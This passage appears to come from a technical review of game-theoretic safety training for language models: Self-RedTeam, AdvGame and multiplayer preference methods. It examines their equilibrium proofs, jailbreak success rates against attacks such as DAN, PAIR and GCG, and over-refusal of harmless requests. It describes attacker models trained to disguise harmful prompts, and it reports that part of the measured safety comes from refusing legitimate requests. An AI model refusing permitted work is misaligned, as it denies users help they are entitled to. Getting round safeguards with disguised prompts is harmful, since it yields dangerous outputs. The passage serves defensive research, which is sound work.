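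The actual training rewards discourage this. The defender gains r_harm for a harmless response and loses r_harm for a harmful one. It also gains r_refusal for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses r_refusal for doing the opposite. Refusing a harmless prompt therefore scores r_harm − r_refusal, and giving a harmful response to it scores r_refusal − r_harm. Safe responses score above zero and unsafe ones below zero only if r_harm is larger than r_refusal.

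Liu and colleagues also add rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the original request's intent, which break the zero-sum structure. They suggest treating these rewards as constraints on which policies each player may use, and say that the theorem then applies unchanged. But one constraint forbids the defender from refusing harmless questions, which excludes the always-refuse policy that step 3 depends on. The proof can be repaired if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, for example one that refuses all harmful requests and helps with all harmless ones. Such a defender exists if a policy can be any table of prompts and answers. It is much less clear that a real network can express this policy, which is what the training is meant to produce.

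Step 2 needs an attacker that can send any prompt, but the rules on intent and format already exclude some prompts. Training also penalises both roles by 0.01 times their KL divergence from the starting model. If the starting model would write some prompt with probability e^(−300), an attacker that always sent it would lose 3 points to the penalty and could gain at most 2, on a scale from −1 to 1. An unusual prompt of a few hundred words can therefore expose a real weakness that the penalised attacker has no incentive to exploit.

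The proof also treats the defender's answer to each prompt as fixed. Language models usually sample their answers, and in that case the argument bounds only the average rating. A defender that gives an unsafe answer half the time and a top-rated safe answer the other half averages zero, which the theorem allows. If the highest rating for a safe answer is s, the unsafe share can be as high as s/(1 + s). The unsafe share has to be zero only if no safe answer to that prompt rates above zero.

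A harsher penalty would narrow this gap. If unsafe answers scored −99 and safe ones at most 1, an average score of zero or more would mean that at most 1% of answers were unsafe. That could still be many unsafe answers for a service that answers millions of prompts, and a penalty this large would make refusal the safest choice whenever the defender was in doubt.

Finally, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches it. Liu and colleagues call the theorem "not a guarantee of convergence to one".

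### How safe were the trained defenders?

Self-RedTeam did make models safer. The table gives results before and after training for Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of that Llama model with its safety training removed. The first two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to disguised harmful requests from two test sets. The last column shows how often it answered harmless requests that looked suspicious.

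| | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% → 37% | 13% → 6% | 99% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 21% | 26% → 14% | 98% → 94% |
| Llama without safety training | 99% → 24% | 65% → 22% | 99% → 81% |

None of these defenders is close to what the theorem describes. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's success rate at avoiding harm levelled off near 100% during training, yet Qwen gave harmful answers to 37% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The defender had learnt to beat the attacker it trained with, which was evidently far from the strongest. The tests also used a sampling temperature of zero, so they don't measure how often a defender that samples its answers would give a harmful one.

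Each round of the game has one prompt and one answer, so the game doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several messages. Against an automated multi-message attacker, Qwen2.5-14B's failure rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

Training the attacker still helped. A defender that had the same additional fine-tuning but trained on a fixed set of attacks failed on 51% of the WildJailbreak requests. An attacker that trained against a fixed defender came to use a single tactic in 86% of its attempts, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

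The zero-sum game alone didn't determine how cautious the model became. When Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step and the additional fine-tuning, Llama's harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell to 2%, but it answered only 53% of the harmless requests. With both in place, it answered 94% of them.

### Separate models with different aims

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) present AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models instead of sharing parameters between them as Self-RedTeam does. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is already an unsafe defender. Sharing parameters may also teach the attacker to refuse its task, or mix up what each role is supposed to learn.

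The AdvGame paper also argues that the game shouldn't be zero-sum. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. Learning to resist that does little for safety. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other, complying with harmful requests or deflecting harmless ones. The defender is rewarded for doing the opposite, and the attacker gains nothing from gibberish.

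A separate judge checks that the rewritten prompt keeps the original meaning. A language model judges the rest by comparing two answers at a time instead of scoring each one, and both players are subject to a KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues claim that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They argue that the defender's best answer to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker, so it can be found prompt by prompt, and the attacker's best reply then follows from it.

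This argument lets the defender's policy depend on the original request and on whether that request was harmful. If it could, the attacker would have no effect on what the equilibrium defender does and would matter only in training, by choosing the prompts on which a limited network practises. But a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. A question about the dose of a medicine could come from a nurse or from someone who wants to hurt a relative. The best answer depends on how often the attacker sends the question for each reason, so the defender's problem can't be solved separately from the attacker's.

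Even a unique equilibrium doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. For a fixed reward, the KL penalty keeps the probability of every answer the starting model can give above zero, including harmful ones. The equilibrium guarantees only that neither model can improve its own penalized objective while the other stays fixed.

AdvGame nevertheless scores better than Self-RedTeam on most tests. The top four rows use fixed prompts, and the next two use attacks that adapt to the model under test. Every row except the last gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

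| | Qwen2.5-7B: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B: before | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 29.7% | 9.8% | 2.1% |
| Adaptive, readable text (PAIR) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
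| Adaptive, unreadable text (GCG) | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame has no clear advantage against unreadable text, which its attacker never learnt to write. Its Llama defender also refuses 30% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking requests, so some of the safety comes from over-refusal. (The Self-RedTeam figure for Llama is 73% here but 94% in the earlier table. Paulus and colleagues retrained that model and judged its answers differently, so the two tables shouldn't be compared.)

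It is less clear that separate models and different aims produced the improvement. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded against several versions of the Qwen defender.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores (GRPO) | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| – attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
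| – judge rates one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| – no running average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The version of AdvGame with numerical scores is the closest to Self-RedTeam, but it uses separate models and a game that isn't zero-sum. It is much better on WildJailbreak and slightly better on the other two tests, though it also had a larger judge. Comparing answers in pairs matters more, as does generating training answers from a running average of past parameters instead of the current ones, which steadies training. Without that average, AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three tests.

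Stopping the attacker from improving does less damage than either of those changes. It roughly doubles the failures on WildJailbreak but makes almost no difference on HarmBench. So most of AdvGame's safety seems to come from how the defender learns, and a smaller part from having an opponent that adapts.

Running the finished attacker against its own defender is a direct but limited test of the equilibrium. With ten attempts per request, the attacker still succeeded on 11% of HarmBench's requests for Qwen and 10% for Llama. An attacker trained from scratch against the frozen defender might succeed on more requests.

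### Several opponents at once

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) returns to preferences between answers, but its method, MNPO, has each policy compete against several others instead of one. Each policy also receives a penalty for distance from a reference model. The paper argues that a single opponent is too narrow a test when people's preferences vary, and it reports higher scores than two-player methods on instruction-following benchmarks.

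What the equilibrium guarantees depends on how the game scores a contest among several answers. One option is to average a policy's win rates against each opponent. Adding opponents then doesn't change the two-player condition for a symmetric equilibrium, in which every player uses the same policy π⋆, because a rival has the same average win rate against several copies of π⋆ as against one. Under this scoring, any gain from a population must come from better training on the way to the equilibrium.

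The other option is to show all the answers to a user, who picks one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (January 2026) uses this game to study a model that offers k answers to each prompt and lets the user choose. It has k + 1 players, each of whom submits one answer and tries to have it picked. At a symmetric equilibrium, each player wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and a player who switches to another policy can't do better. So if a model draws k answers from π⋆ and any rival offers one, the user picks one of the model's answers with probability at least

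k / (k + 1)

With two answers this is 67%, and with nine it is 90%. No method can guarantee more in general. Suppose there are very many possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. A rival that answers at random will then almost never repeat one of the model's k answers, and its answer will be the user's favourite of the k + 1 with probability 1/(k + 1).

The two-player equilibrium can waste the additional answers. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium policy always gives A. Offering A twice is no better than offering it once, and a rival that offers B wins 49% of the time. In the three-player game, if a share w of users prefers A and w is between one third and two thirds, the symmetric equilibrium policy gives A with probability 3w − 1, which is 53% for a 51–49 split. Two answers drawn from this policy win two thirds of the time against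 either A or B. As the number of players grows, the probability of A approaches 51%, so the model gives each answer about as often as users prefer it.

The tradeoff is that a single answer from the 53–47 policy is slightly weaker, winning 49.5% of the time against a rival that always gives A. The guarantee also assumes that users can read several answers and know which one serves them best. That assumption suits drafts or restaurant suggestions better than medical questions, where a reader may choose the most reassuring answer.

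### Why two-player convergence proofs don't carry over

In the two-player game, the equilibrium policy wins at least 50% of the time whatever the opponent does, but it has no such guarantee against several opponents. Suppose half of users prefer answer A and half prefer answer B, so the three-player equilibrium policy gives each answer half the time. If one opponent always answers A and the other always answers B, a player using this policy always splits its supporters with one of them and wins only 25% of the time, well below one third. Equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

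With two opponents, playing against the average of past policies is also no longer equivalent to playing against them round by round. In the two-player game, an answer's win rate against the average policy equals the average of its win rates against each past policy, and the convergence proof for plain self-play depends on this equality. It can fail with two opponents because the payoff depends on the combination of their answers. Suppose both opponents answer A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. A player who always answers A wins one third of the time in odd rounds and half the time in even rounds, or 41.7% on average. Against two opponents who each draw independently from the 50–50 average policy, the same player wins only 33.3% of the time.

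No general theorem can guarantee that simple learning rules such as fictitious play converge in three-player zero-sum games. Any two-player game that isn't zero-sum can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who makes no choices and whose payoff offsets the other two players' total. Adding this player to Shapley's example, in which fictitious play never converges, gives a three-player zero-sum game in which it still never converges.

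Particular multiplayer games can still behave well. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* proves convergence guarantees for self-play in the games it defines, and a short calculation for three players shows why the game in which users pick a favourite is easier than most. Suppose each user ranks the answers and picks at random between identical ones. For one user, let G(t) be the probability that an answer from some policy π ranks below position t, and let G⋆(t) be the same for π⋆. The probability that π⋆ beats two answers from π is

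∫ G² dG⋆ = 1 − 2 ∫ G · G⋆ dG ≥ 1 − ∫ G² dG − ∫ (G⋆)² dG

The equality follows from integration by parts, and the inequality holds because 2G · G⋆ is at most G² + (G⋆)². On the right, the first integral is the probability that π beats two copies of itself, which is one third. The second integral is the probability that π beats two copies of π⋆, and at equilibrium this is at most one third on average over users. So π⋆ wins at least one third of the time against two copies of any policy.

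This inequality replaces the two-player 50% property when both opponents use the same policy, as in self-play. The calculation requires each user to have a ranking. The inequality may not hold for a judge whose own preferences are cyclic, and policies near an equilibrium of the game under such a judge may not converge to it.
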